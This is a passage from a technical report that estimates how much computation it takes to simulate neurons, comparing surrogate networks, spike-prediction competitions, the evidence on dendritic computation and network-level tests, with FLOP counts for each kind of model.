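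This score makes the fit look better than it is, because only about one millisecond in a thousand contains a spike. To turn probabilities into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 per cent, which produces about two false alarms per second, compared with about one real spike. Some of these false alarms may be real spikes predicted at slightly the wrong time, since a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

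Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913, compared with 0.9769 for a network of the same depth and width on the full model.

### Counting the network's operations

The network uses each weight once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition. The number of FLOPs per simulated millisecond is therefore twice the number of weights. From the published code, Carlsmith took each layer to look back 35 ms:

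first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 ms × 128 units = 5.73 million weights

next six layers: 6 × 128 inputs × 35 ms × 128 units = 3.44 million weights

total: 9.17 million weights × 2 = 18.3 million FLOPs per simulated millisecond

The nonlinear functions and the final output add only a few thousand operations. Carlsmith rounds the total up to 20 million per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The windows in the actual network may differ from those in the estimate, because Beniaguev and colleagues write that they gave the first layer a longer window than the other layers. The lead author nevertheless told Carlsmith that the estimate looked about right.

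The surrogate takes 18.3 million FLOPs per millisecond, about as much arithmetic as solving the equations of a cell with a full dendritic tree. Beniaguev and colleagues report that it still ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model. This is probably because its arithmetic consists of large, regular multiplications, which GPUs perform close to their peak speed.

Most of the first layer's arithmetic multiplies weights by zero, because only about 16 of the 1,278 inputs carry a spike in any given millisecond. A program that handled only the arriving spikes would add 35 × 128 = 4,480 weights for each one, or about 72,000 additions per millisecond instead of 11.5 million FLOPs. The total for the network would fall to 7.0 million FLOPs.

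The same distinction matters for the model without NMDA receptors, because removing the receptors gives a large saving only when the count is limited to arriving spikes. If the one-layer network that imitates this model looked back 43 ms, as the one-layer network for the full model did, it had 1,278 × 43 × 128 = 7.0 million weights and took 14.1 million FLOPs per millisecond, only 23 per cent less than the seven-layer network. When only arriving spikes are counted, it takes roughly 0.1 million FLOPs per millisecond, about 70 times fewer than the seven-layer network's 7.0 million.

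### A surrogate with its own memory

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the convolutional network was large because it suited the task badly. A real neuron carries its past forward in its voltages and channels, whereas a convolutional network has to read the recent input again every millisecond. Their surrogate, the ELM neuron, has memory units that fade over time, much like the voltage of an LIF neuron. It repeats four steps every millisecond:

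s ← κ_s × s + w × x

Δm = tanh(network(s, κ_m × m))

m ← κ_m × m + λ × (1 − κ_m) × Δm

output = weighted sum of m

Here x holds the arriving spikes, w the synaptic weights and s a fading trace of each input. The memory units m are the neuron's internal state. A small network with one hidden layer takes the traces and memory as input and outputs a change Δm, which tanh keeps between −1 and 1. The factors κ_s and κ_m set how quickly the traces and memory fade, and λ scales Δm.

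Spieler and colleagues used 20 memory units and a hidden layer of 40 units for the pyramidal cell. These sizes determine the number of operations, if each exponential in the tanh function counts as ten.

| Part of the 1 ms update | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| 1,278 traces, three operations each | 3,834 |
| hidden layer, (1,278 + 20) × 40 weights | 103,840 |
| proposed changes, 40 × 20 weights | 1,600 |
| tanh, memory update, output and small terms | about 520 |
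| **Total** | **about 110,000** |

The ELM neuron therefore takes about 170 times fewer operations than the convolutional network. It has 53,000 parameters and reaches an AUC of 0.991, which Beniaguev and colleagues had treated as good enough. It also predicts the voltage better.

Nearly all of the remaining arithmetic again handles inputs that are mostly zero. All the traces decay with the same time constant, 5 ms, and the hidden layer adds them up with different weights. A program can therefore store and decay the 40 weighted sums instead of the 1,278 traces. Each arriving spike adds one number to each sum. With 16 spikes, this takes 680 operations per millisecond, including the decay. Reading the memory units takes another 1,600, and the last two rows of the table stay the same. The total is about 4,400 FLOPs per millisecond, for the same output apart from rounding. That is less than the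 11,800 FLOPs that an HH point neuron takes with forward Euler and 0.01 ms steps.

Spieler and colleagues also built a version called Branch-ELM, which first adds up neighbouring inputs along 45 artificial branches. It needs only 8,104 parameters, about a seventh as many as the ordinary ELM neuron. This works because neighbouring channels in the data usually belong to the same dendrite, and scrambling their order makes the fit worse. A program that updates all 4,500 of Branch-ELM's synapses separately takes about 25,000 FLOPs per millisecond. But the branches only add, so their weights can be merged with those of the hidden layer. This turns Branch-ELM into an ordinary ELM neuron, so its lowest operation count is the same 4,400 FLOPs.

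The table compares the surrogates for the full cell. The LSTM is a standard artificial network with memory, and its count assumes 50 hidden units, a size consistent with its number of parameters.

| Surrogate | Parameters | FLOPs per ms, all inputs | FLOPs per ms, arriving spikes only | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 9.2 million | 18.3 million | 7.0 million | 0.991 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 530,000 | 27,000 | about 0.991 |
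| ELM | 53,000 | 110,000 | 4,400 | about 0.991 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 25,000 | 4,400 | above 0.991 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 17,000 | 2,700 | 0.9915 |
| Fitted LIF neuron | 1,280 | 2,600 | 21 | 0.912 |

The LIF neuron in the last row did far worse, even with trained input weights and a trained time constant. Its voltage error was 2.29 mV, against 0.66 mV for the smaller Branch-ELM. Spieler and colleagues suspect that the LIF neuron never reached its firing threshold. Adding adaptation did not help. The simulated cell is therefore harder to imitate than a simple point neuron would be, but a few thousand operations per millisecond are enough to reach the accuracy that once took millions.

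### From network size to neuron complexity

Beniaguev and colleagues suggest using the size of a surrogate as an index of a neuron's computational power. They call that size an upper bound because their training might have missed a much smaller network that does equally well. They searched only two types of network. The ELM neuron confirmed that the bound was loose.

Even within the convolutional design, the operation count is partly arbitrary. Beniaguev and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on how they divided the total time window among the layers. With 35 ms per layer, the seven layers together cover 239 ms of input. If the first layer covered only 5 ms and the others 40 ms each, the network would still cover 239 ms but would have 4.75 million weights instead of 9.17 million. If the accuracy holds at this split, the FLOP count for the same neuron falls by almost half.

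Their test on an integrate-and-fire neuron shows how large the error can be. With 100 synapses and an 80 ms window, a single artificial unit reproduced the neuron with an AUC of 0.9971. The unit has 8,000 weights and takes 16,000 FLOPs per millisecond, whereas the LIF equation takes 5, plus an occasional addition when a spike arrives. An estimate based on the unit alone would be about 3,000 times too high. Most of the excess comes from multiplying weights by zero when no spike has arrived, but even a program that handled only the arriving spikes would need about 26 additions per millisecond, because it would have to add each spike's fading effect every millisecond for 80 ms.

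A network without memory needs especially large amounts of computation to imitate a slow current. In the pyramidal cell model, the current through NMDA receptors fades over about 70 ms, compared with 3 ms for the faster excitatory receptors. Some of the extra network size that NMDA receptors required may therefore reflect how long their effects last. Duration cannot explain all of it, because the cell model also combines its inputs nonlinearly. Even the ELM neuron, which has a memory, fitted much worse when Spieler and colleagues removed its hidden layer.

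Their other tests measure its complexity more directly. An accurate fit needed between 10 and 20 memory units, compared with two variables in the Izhikevich model and four in the HH model. Memory units that faded over around 25 ms were the most useful, and this is close to the usual time constant of a cortical cell's membrane. However, these numbers describe how hard the cell's behavior is to predict, not its parts, because a surrogate's variables do not correspond to particular channels or dendrites.

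The shape of a dendrite is another reason to expect a small surrogate. Carlsmith credits the argument to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. If each dendritic branch applies a nonlinear function to the sum of its own inputs, and the branches join as a tree, a cell cannot have more of these functions than inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOPs per step, and dividing the inputs among ten nonlinear branches raises this only to 1,120. The same reasoning gives a maximum of about 15,000 FLOPs per millisecond for the pyramidal cell, assuming one nonlinear function for each of its 1,278 inputs. This is close to the straightforward count for the smaller Branch-ELM.

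The argument assumes that signals flow only towards the soma. In real dendrites, spikes also travel back out, which lets one branch affect another. Several experts Carlsmith consulted found the argument plausible, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical.

### Random input and lifelike input

A surrogate trained on random input has to predict the cell's response to patterns that may rarely occur in an animal, so some of its size may be needed only to reproduce behaviour that the brain does not use. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, tested a model of a different cell, a pyramidal neuron from the rodent hippocampus, with input designed to resemble that of an animal running around a circular track. The model had 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs. A two-layer network of simple nonlinear units explained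 96 per cent of the variance in the voltage at the soma, about as much as more complex networks.

This supports the view that lifelike input makes a neuron easier to imitate, but the cell changed along with the input, so the comparison does not isolate the input's effect. The measures also differed, because Kim and colleagues predicted the voltage with the soma's spike mechanism switched off, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues predicted spikes as well.

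Kim and colleagues also found that, despite the 96 per cent figure, their simple surrogates systematically missed spikelets, small, brief jumps in the soma's voltage caused by sodium spikes in the dendrites. Spikelets contribute little to the variance but strongly affect when the cell fires. Even arrangements with more than two layers explained less than 70 per cent of the variance caused by the dendritic sodium channels. Units with their own internal dynamics performed more than twice as well as units without them.

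Kim and colleagues predicted the cell's spikes from its voltage, once with dendritic spikes and once without. The predictions were much worse without dendritic spikes on measures based on matching individual spikes, but the AUC was about the same, because the huge number of moments without a spike dominates it. An AUC of 0.991 for the layer 5 cell is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate has captured the timing of its spikes.

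Lifelike input can also bring out complexity in a neuron that random input does not. In the hippocampal model, some synapses that were active at the same place on the track sat close together on one dendrite, which allowed dendritic spikes to form. Beniaguev and colleagues spread random input evenly over the dendritic tree, which makes strong local clusters less common. A surrogate trained on random input could therefore be larger or smaller than it needs to be to imitate the neuron in a living animal.

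Some evidence suggests that a network trained on random input can also predict responses to other patterns. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network with four hidden units on random input to nine synapses along a single dendrite. They then activated the synapses 5 ms apart in different orders, a pattern very unlikely to occur in training. The network's predicted peak voltages had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the detailed model. However, this test covered only one branch, and the order of nine inputs is much simpler than the activity of a whole dendritic tree.

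### What a good fit can still miss

If a detailed neuron model leaves out something important, an accurate surrogate leaves it out too. Carlsmith points out that nobody knows how well these models match real neurons, partly because experimenters cannot yet measure all the inputs a dendrite receives in a living animal. Both the convolutional network and the ELM neuron also imitate just one cell type, with fixed synapses.

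Slow processes are another gap, because Spieler and colleagues trained the ELM neuron on samples 500 ms long and ignored the first 150 ms when measuring its errors. A change in excitability that builds up over several seconds would hardly affect the network's score. An extra memory unit for such a process might add only a few hundred operations per millisecond, but simulating learning at thousands of synapses could add far more.

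Even if imitating a neuron takes a large network, the neuron itself may not be able to do everything a network of that size can. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do the supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing this directly by teaching a pyramidal neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If a single cell succeeded at tasks that otherwise need a large network, the case for high estimates would be much stronger. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, was very sceptical that a single cell could.

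Complex units can be useful, at least in artificial networks. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built networks of modified ELM neurons and varied the number and complexity of the neurons while keeping the total parameter count fixed. For predicting the next character in Wikipedia text, the best layer had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times as many parameters, the best layer had 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each. An intermediate balance between the number and complexity of neurons was also best when they fixed the number of FLOPs instead.

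These sizes are close to the 10 to 20 memory units needed to imitate the pyramidal cell. The match may be a coincidence, because the networks learned by a method that brains probably do not use, and brains evolved under limits on energy and space as well as parameters. Still, the result suggests that replacing each complex neuron with a simple one could require more neurons to do the same work, so a network whose neurons each need little compute may still need a lot in total.

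## Deciding how much detail the neuron model needs

Whether a simple neuron model is good enough depends on what it has to reproduce. Researchers test models at four levels, and a model can pass at one and fail at another.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Firing patterns | The equations can produce the right kinds of response | Whether the model fires when a particular cell would |
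| Spike times in a recorded cell | The model turns a given current into spikes as that cell does | How the cell's dendrites produce the current, if the experimenter injects it at the soma |
| Network activity | Errors in single neurons do not upset the activity measured | Whatever nobody measured, and whatever both networks omit |
| Task performance | A network of these neurons can do the task | Other tasks, and whether the brain does it the same way |

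Izhikevich's test of firing patterns relies mostly on simple pulses of current. Naud and Gerstner (2012) point out in *Can We Predict Every Spike?* that these pulses have little in common with the input a neuron receives in the brain. They also note that a model with accurate spike times automatically gets global features right, such as the distribution of intervals between spikes. A model can get those features right without accurate spike times, so spike times are the more demanding test.

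### Competitions to predict spikes

In 2007, researchers at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne started a yearly competition to predict the spikes of real neurons. *The quantitative single-neuron modeling competition* (Jolivet, Schürmann and colleagues, 2008) describes the first two rounds. In the main challenge of 2007, experimenters injected a randomly fluctuating current into the soma of a pyramidal cell in a slice of rat cortex and recorded the voltage. They repeated each current four times to see how consistently the cell responded. Entrants received some currents with the recordings, to tune their models, and others without, for which they had to predict the spikes to within 2 ms.

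The score counts the predicted spikes that fall close enough to a real one and subtracts the number expected by chance:

score = (matches − chance matches) / (average number of spikes × (1 − 2 × rate × tolerance))

Suppose the cell and the model each fire 100 spikes in 20 seconds, and 70 of them match to within 2 ms. A random spike train with the same rate of 5 spikes per second would match about two, so the score is 68/(100 × 0.98), or 0.69. The organisers then divided this by the score they got from comparing one of the cell's repetitions with another. If that second score is 0.85, the model's final score is 0.82. A model therefore loses no points for failing to predict spikes that the cell does not repeat.

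In 2008, the organisers replaced the random current with random excitatory and inhibitory conductances, which are closer to the input a neuron receives in a living brain. The plain LIF model scored 48 out of 100. The four best entries scored between 84 and 91, and all had adaptation, a moving threshold or both. Two were versions of the AdEx model. The top entry was a linear model with a moving threshold, although it had the advantage of using different parameters for each test stimulus. Jolivet and colleagues conclude that a standard LIF model cannot account for the range of firing rates and patterns that even one neuron produces.

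The 2009 round attracted 33 submissions, up from nine. Gerstner and Naud report in *How good are neuron models* (2009) that entrants had 38 seconds of recordings from a pyramidal cell and an inhibitory interneuron, and had to predict the next 22 seconds with a tolerance of 4 ms. The input current came from a simulation of six groups of neurons that changed their firing rates every 200 to 500 ms, so a model had to work for both strong and weak input.

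The winner was an LIF neuron whose threshold jumps after every spike and then decays with three time constants (10, 50 and 200 ms). It had only three free parameters, the size of the jump for each time constant, which was fewer than any other entry. For the pyramidal cell, it scored 76 per cent after adjustment for the cell's reliability, while a plain LIF neuron scored at most 38 per cent on the same data. For the interneuron, the best predictions were about as good as the cell's consistency allowed.

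If each of the three threshold components takes two operations, the winning model needs 11 operations per step. With 0.1 ms steps, that is 110 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, compared with 50 for the plain LIF model. The winning model scored twice as high as the LIF model with a little more than twice the computation.

The competitions provide less evidence about detailed models, because hardly anyone entered one. Gerstner and Naud wrote in 2009 that nobody had submitted a prediction from a detailed model, and suggested that the parameters were too difficult to tune. In a later chapter, they mention a biophysical entry that missed the deadline and would have come third. They also report that adding Hodgkin-Huxley channels to a model with adaptation does not substantially improve predictions.

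Tuning has become easier since then. *Single-neuron models linking electrophysiology, morphology, and transcriptomics across cortical cell types* (2022) describes an automated procedure that produced 9,200 detailed models from recordings of 230 mouse neurons. A new competition could now test detailed models more fairly, but they would have limited room to improve on the best threshold models, at least for the interneuron.

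A model that scores 76 per cent still gets about a quarter of the predictable spikes wrong. Whether this matters depends on the network. Cortical neurons do not respond identically to the same input, so a circuit has to tolerate some random variation in spike times. But it may not tolerate systematic errors. For example, a model may always fire too late after a pause.

### Models of 645 mouse neurons

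The competitions used very few cells. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, fitted simple models to 645 neurons from the mouse visual cortex, recorded at the Allen Institute. They started with the LIF model and added mechanisms, up to a model with five variables. They tuned each model to a single neuron using noisy currents injected at the soma, then tested it on new noise of the same kind. They measured the proportion of the variance in spike timing that the model explained at a resolution of 10 ms, again relative to the neuron's own consistency.

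The operation counts below are hand counts that follow the same rules as the earlier ones. The other figures are medians, in per cent.

| Model | FLOPs per step | All neurons | Inhibitory | Excitatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIF | 5 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 68.0 |
| LIF with a realistic reset and a threshold that rises after spikes | 7 | 67.7 | 73.6 | 65.2 |
| LIF with two currents that follow each spike | 9 | 72.4 | 80.7 | 67.5 |
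| All of the above | 11 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 72.0 |
| All of the above, and a threshold that follows the voltage | 16 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 74.8 |

The most elaborate model takes about three times as many operations as the LIF model and gains 7 percentage points. The rows are not exactly comparable, because the models with realistic resets needed an extra type of recording that was available for only about 254 of the neurons.

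Extra detail did not always help. The realistic reset made the voltage between spikes more accurate but the spike times less accurate, and it helped only when combined with the currents that follow each spike. Choosing a model by how well it reproduced the voltage would therefore have meant picking the wrong one for predicting spikes.

How well a model fit depended more on the cell type than on the choice of model. The plain LIF model explained 93 per cent of the variance for interneurons that contain the protein parvalbumin, most of which fire fast and regularly. For one group of excitatory cells in the deepest layer of the cortex, it explained 60 per cent, and the most elaborate model explained only 64 per cent.

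The LIF model did much better here than in the competitions. The longer tolerance used by Teeter and colleagues may not be the main reason, since Naud and Gerstner found that their score hardly changes for tolerances between about 2 and 15 ms. The cells, the input and the measure also differed. The input in the 2009 competition kept switching between levels of activity, which is particularly hard for a model without adaptation.

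### Why current at the soma does not test dendrites

A point neuron model could predict every spike in an experiment where current is injected at the soma and still fail in a network. In a living brain, a pyramidal cell's dendrites combine the signals from its synapses into the current that reaches the soma. The experimenter supplies this combined current directly, so the model only has to convert it into spikes. In a network, the model would also have to compute the current from thousands of separate synapses.

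Part of the 2009 competition addressed this problem. Experimenters injected current at the soma of a pyramidal cell and into its apical dendrite, 600 to 700 µm away. The best entry was again a threshold model, with two added equations for the dendrite, and it scored 84 per cent.

*Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites* measures the dendrite's contribution more directly, by comparing two models of layer 5 pyramidal cells that received current at both the soma and the dendrite. The model whose dendrite could generate its own spikes scored 72 per cent, close to the best results for current at the soma alone. The model with a passive dendrite, which only passes current on, scored 53 per cent.

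This cell type therefore needs an active dendrite, but one extra compartment may be enough for this kind of input. A dendritic voltage and one slow current, switched on by a single exponential function, would add roughly 25 operations per step to the winning threshold model's 11. With 0.1 ms steps, the total is about 350 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, far below the millions that a full dendritic tree needs.

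Current injected through two electrodes cannot reproduce the input from thousands of synapses. All the dendritic current entered at one point on the thick apical trunk, so the experiments did not test the effect of inputs clustered on a thin branch.

The 2009 competition also included a recording of a neuron in a living animal's lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The winning threshold model predicted 90.5 per cent of the neuron's spikes from the actual input it received from the retina. But modellers can predict much of such a neuron's activity from a single retinal neuron, so it has far fewer inputs to combine than a cortical pyramidal cell.

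### The case for dendritic detail

Thin dendritic branches can produce spikes of their own. If a cluster of active synapses raises a branch's voltage enough, the NMDA current grows and produces an NMDA spike, which can make the soma fire a short burst. Sodium channels in these branches produce faster local spikes, which can trigger precisely timed spikes at the soma.

Calcium spikes involve larger parts of the dendritic tree. In a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a spike at the soma travels back up the apical dendrite. If strong input arrives near the top of the dendrite at about the same time, the two together can trigger a long calcium spike. This lets the cell detect when inputs to its lower and upper parts coincide. A point neuron adds both inputs into one voltage, so it cannot distinguish them.

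In *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003) simulated in detail a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, and activated dozens of synapses in many arrangements. A simple formula predicted how fast the cell fired. In this formula, each of the cell's several dozen thin branches applies an S-shaped function to the sum of its own inputs, and the soma then combines the results. If real neurons work like this, one pyramidal cell is a small two-layer network, and a point neuron model leaves out the first layer.

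Experiments on living tissue soon supported the idea. *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells* (2004) reported the effects of stimulating pairs of sites on the thin dendrites of rat cortical neurons. Nearby inputs on the same branch combined according to an S-shaped curve, while inputs on different branches added linearly, so no rule that treats all of a cell's inputs alike can produce both results.

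These experiments used brain slices or computer models, where the experimenter decides which synapses are active, so they don't show how often dendritic spikes occur in a behaving animal. *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues, 2026) measured calcium, which rises during spikes, in 34 hippocampal neurons while mice ran through virtual corridors. Within about 100 µm of the soma, activity in the dendrites closely followed activity in the soma. Further out, the match was weaker, and some events were much larger in the dendrite than at the soma, which suggests that they began in the dendrite.

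They identified two types of event. Slow calcium plateaus spread through the whole visible dendritic tree and contributed to the cell's tendency to fire at particular places. A few times, the cell began to fire at a new place after a plateau, a sign that the plateau had changed the strength of the cell's synapses. Faster calcium spikes stayed more local, and the soma was often more active for a while afterwards.

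The link with learning is probably the best argument for including dendrites. In a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, researchers have found that a single plateau can strengthen synapses that were active several seconds before or after it. A model that predicts spikes perfectly over half a second could miss this change and so produce the wrong behaviour a minute later.

Most recordings from awake animals nevertheless show less independent activity in dendrites than researchers had expected from work on slices. In their review, Raus Balind and colleagues note that dendrites mostly fire together with the soma and that separate local signals are relatively rare. Calcium measurements could miss some of these signals because they do not detect voltage changes too small to cause a spike.

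Voltage imaging, which uses proteins whose brightness changes with the membrane potential, can detect smaller voltage changes. *Voltage imaging as a window into neural computation* (Keijser and Sadeh, 2026) reviews such experiments, including one in which individual branches of hippocampal cells did not act as separate compartments. This counts against the two-layer model, at least for that cell type. Other experiments found separate compartments at the smaller scale of dendritic spines, the tiny protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses. Nobody has yet recorded these small voltage changes throughout a whole dendritic tree in a living animal.

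*Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (August 2026) reports voltage imaging in the dendrites of cortical pyramidal cells in living mice. Single synaptic signals became much weaker as they spread along the dendrite. A point neuron can capture this by giving distant synapses smaller weights, so weakening alone does not require a detailed model. But it does mean that a distant synapse has to act together with its neighbours to have much effect on the soma, and local dendritic spikes are one way to do that.

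### Capturing dendrites with a few extra operations

Even if dendrites matter, a model may not need hundreds of compartments to include their effect, as the formula of Poirazi and colleagues shows. Each branch needs one multiplication for the decay of its summed input, 12 operations for the S-shaped function if an exponential counts as ten, and two more to pass the result to the soma. That is 15 operations per branch, or 600 per update for 40 branches. If 1 ms steps are short enough, the whole dendritic layer needs half the computation usually estimated for an HH point neuron.

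The formula predicts only the firing rate. The surrogates that predict each spike of a layer 5 cell need at least 2,700 FLOPs per millisecond, which is still less than a thousandth of what the detailed model of the cell needs.

Another shortcut models the interaction between inputs as a multiplication. According to *NSPDI-SNN* (2025), a design for efficient spiking networks, experiments have shown that dendritic integration follows a bilinear rule, in which the response to two inputs equals the sum of their separate responses plus a constant times their product. The extra term takes only three operations per pair of inputs. But a cell with 10,000 synapses has about 50 million pairs, so computing the term for each one would take more operations than a full multicompartment model. Adding up the inputs on each of 40 branches first leaves only 780 pairs, which take about 2,300 operations.

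These shortcuts work only if a dendrite's effect depends on a few summary quantities, such as the total input to each branch. This is not always true, as the simple surrogates for a hippocampal cell missed its spikelets. Units with internal dynamics did better but take more operations.

Learning could take more computation than dendritic spikes. If a plateau changes every synapse that was active in the previous few seconds, the model needs a record of recent activity at each synapse. Updating 10,000 such records every millisecond would take 10,000 FLOPs each time, more than any of the shortcuts above. A program can avoid most of this work by updating a record only when a spike arrives, but the remaining work then counts toward the synapse term.

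### Replacing detailed neurons in a network

Errors in single neurons may cancel out or grow in a network, so researchers also compare whole networks built from different neuron models. In 2020, Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex in two versions, one with biophysically detailed neurons and one with generalised integrate-and-fire neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and outputs. The versions contain 17 classes of cell and more than 100 neuron models.

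Only the core of the detailed version, which has a radius of 400 µm, uses multicompartment neurons. A ring of LIF neurons surrounds it out to 845 µm to prevent artefacts at the edge. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex*, a later work that uses the model, gives 51,978 neurons for its patch. If that patch is the core and the density is the same everywhere, the full model has about 230,000 neurons, and fewer than a quarter of them are detailed.

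The researchers said in *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits* (2020), while answering questions at a conference, that the two versions of the model had performed similarly on the metrics they tested. *Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* describes a different result from their earlier model of one cortical layer, a network of 45,000 neurons. When they simplified that network drastically, many of its responses to visual stimuli stayed qualitatively the same, but its numerical results matched those of the more detailed version less closely.

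The neuron model may not be the only reason for the difference. The LIF neurons in the layer 4 model had no adaptation, and their synapses delivered all their charge at once instead of over several milliseconds. The later point-neuron version used the more capable generalised models. The two studies suggest that a point neuron can replace a detailed one in a network if it has adaptation and reasonable synapses, although neither study tested the two features separately.

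Simpler neuron models take far less computation. The detailed cells in the layer 4 model have between 91 and 264 compartments, with ten types of active conductance at the soma and only a leak in the dendrites. By the counting rules for multicompartment models, such a cell takes roughly 65,000 to 135,000 FLOPs per simulated millisecond, excluding synapses. The most elaborate of Teeter and colleagues' models takes 160 FLOPs per simulated millisecond with 0.1 ms steps, so the detailed cell takes about 400 to 800 times as much computation. If cells in the visual cortex model are similar, the computation per neuron differs by about the same factor between its two versions.

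The dendrites of the layer 4 model contain only a leak, so they cannot produce NMDA or calcium spikes through channels of their own. Agreement between a point-neuron network and a network of this type shows that the shape of a mostly passive dendrite has little effect on the activity measured. This agreement is not evidence that active dendrites are unimportant, because neither network has them.

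The choice of measurements also matters, because two networks can have the same average firing rates but differ in the timing of individual spikes. Agreement on firing rates means little if the modellers adjusted each version's synapses to produce the right rates. Some quantities, such as the voltage halfway along a dendrite, exist only in the detailed version, so they can't be used to test a point neuron against it.

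### Training networks with dendritic units

For a brain compute estimate, the most relevant test is whether a network of simple neurons can perform the same tasks as a network of complex ones. Point neurons have passed this test for some tasks. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* shows that the Allen Institute's model of a cortical patch can perform several visual tasks and is robust in ways that resemble the brain. *DS-VLA* (2026), which presents a robot control system inspired by dendrites, notes that most spiking networks trained for practical purposes still use point neurons.

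Researchers have recently looked for tasks on which dendrites help. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) trained tree-shaped artificial neurons to classify signals by how their inputs vary together. Neurons with several levels of branching did better than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters and approached the best possible result. Neurons with only one level did no better than the ordinary networks.

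This task suits dendrites unusually well because the answer depends on combinations of inputs, not on their sum. The source of the advantage is also unclear, because the tree-shaped neurons had several features that ordinary networks lacked, and removing any one feature moved performance closer to chance.

*Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) compares dendritic trees with point neurons at recognising images. It focuses on shunting inhibition, in which an inhibitory input reduces the effect of nearby excitation by a proportion instead of a fixed amount. In trees, shunting was more accurate than simple addition only when excitatory inputs sufficiently outnumbered inhibitory ones. With four excitatory inputs for each inhibitory one, the advantage of shunting over addition was 4.4 percentage points greater in trees than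 in point neurons. For heavily corrupted images, however, letting each unit pool a broader range of inputs could work better than dividing them among branches.

This study trained its point neurons with settings chosen for the trees. Settings tuned for the point neurons might improve their accuracy and remove some of the trees' advantage.

Other designs use dendrites to give a neuron several timescales. The neuron in *Dendritic Resonate-and-Fire Neuron for Effective and Efficient Long Sequence Modeling* (2025) has several branches whose signals fade at different rates, so it can pick out several frequencies from a long input. *DS-VLA* cites 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues in which a similar variety of time constants made spiking networks more robust and better at learning patterns on several timescales. This takes very little computation, about two operations per step for a branch whose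 signal only fades.

These networks used simplified dendritic branches that combine inputs nonlinearly or retain them for different lengths of time, and none needed a dendrite's detailed biophysics. If a network of HH neurons trained with Jaxley learns a task, that shows only that HH neurons are sufficient for it. Showing that they are useful would require comparing them with a larger network of simpler neurons that uses the same amount of compute, with each type of neuron tuned separately.

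### Choosing a model

The choice starts with the purpose of the simulation. The purpose determines the test, and the cheapest model that passes it is the one to use. In practice this takes four steps:

1. State what the model has to predict, for which cells, and over what length of time.
2. Choose a test that measures this directly, with input similar to what the model will receive in use, and set the pass mark before running it. For spike times, the cell's own consistency is the natural upper limit.
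3. Start with the least detailed model and add one mechanism at a time until a model passes on data that played no part in tuning it.
4. Count the operations for the passing model at the time step it used in the test.

The last step prevents the common mistake of taking evidence of accuracy from a simulation with short time steps and the operation count from one with long time steps.

For several purposes, the table lists the least detailed models that reasonable evidence supports. The counts leave out the synapse term, except for the surrogate, whose count includes its input spikes.

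| Purpose | Suitable test | Model | FLOPs per simulated ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a type of firing pattern | Response to current pulses | Izhikevich, 1 ms steps | 13 |
| Predict spikes from the current at the soma | Spike times for new input | LIF with a moving threshold | 110 |
| Predict spikes from current at the soma and apical dendrite | Spike times with both electrodes | Two compartments, active dendrite | about 350 |
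| Predict the effect of blocking a channel | Recordings with and without the drug | Hodgkin-Huxley | 1,200–11,800 |
| Imitate a detailed cell with over a thousand inputs | Spikes of the detailed model for new input | Small artificial network with memory | 2,700–4,400 |
| Predict voltages within the dendrites | Recordings at several points | Multicompartment | up to several million |

Gerstner and Naud make the same distinction between purposes. They recommend threshold models for studying large networks and how neurons represent information, but note that these models cannot predict the effects of temperature, drugs or changes in the cell's chemical environment.

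When testing the whole system would take too much compute, a modeller can replace some of the simple neurons with detailed ones and see whether the result changes. *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks* (2025) describes the Allen Institute's proposed method for converting a point-neuron network into a detailed one, which would make such checks easier. The detailed neurons need active dendrites if the modeller wants to find out whether dendrites matter.

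Task performance is the appropriate test for an estimate of the compute needed to match the brain's abilities, but nobody can run that test on a whole brain, so estimators have to rely on evidence from single cells and small networks. That evidence supports about 100 FLOPs per millisecond for turning the current at the soma into spikes, and a few hundred to a few thousand if dendrites matter. It does not yet cover learning over seconds or longer, so estimates that include learning need a separate allowance.

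## Adding the neuron model to a whole-brain total

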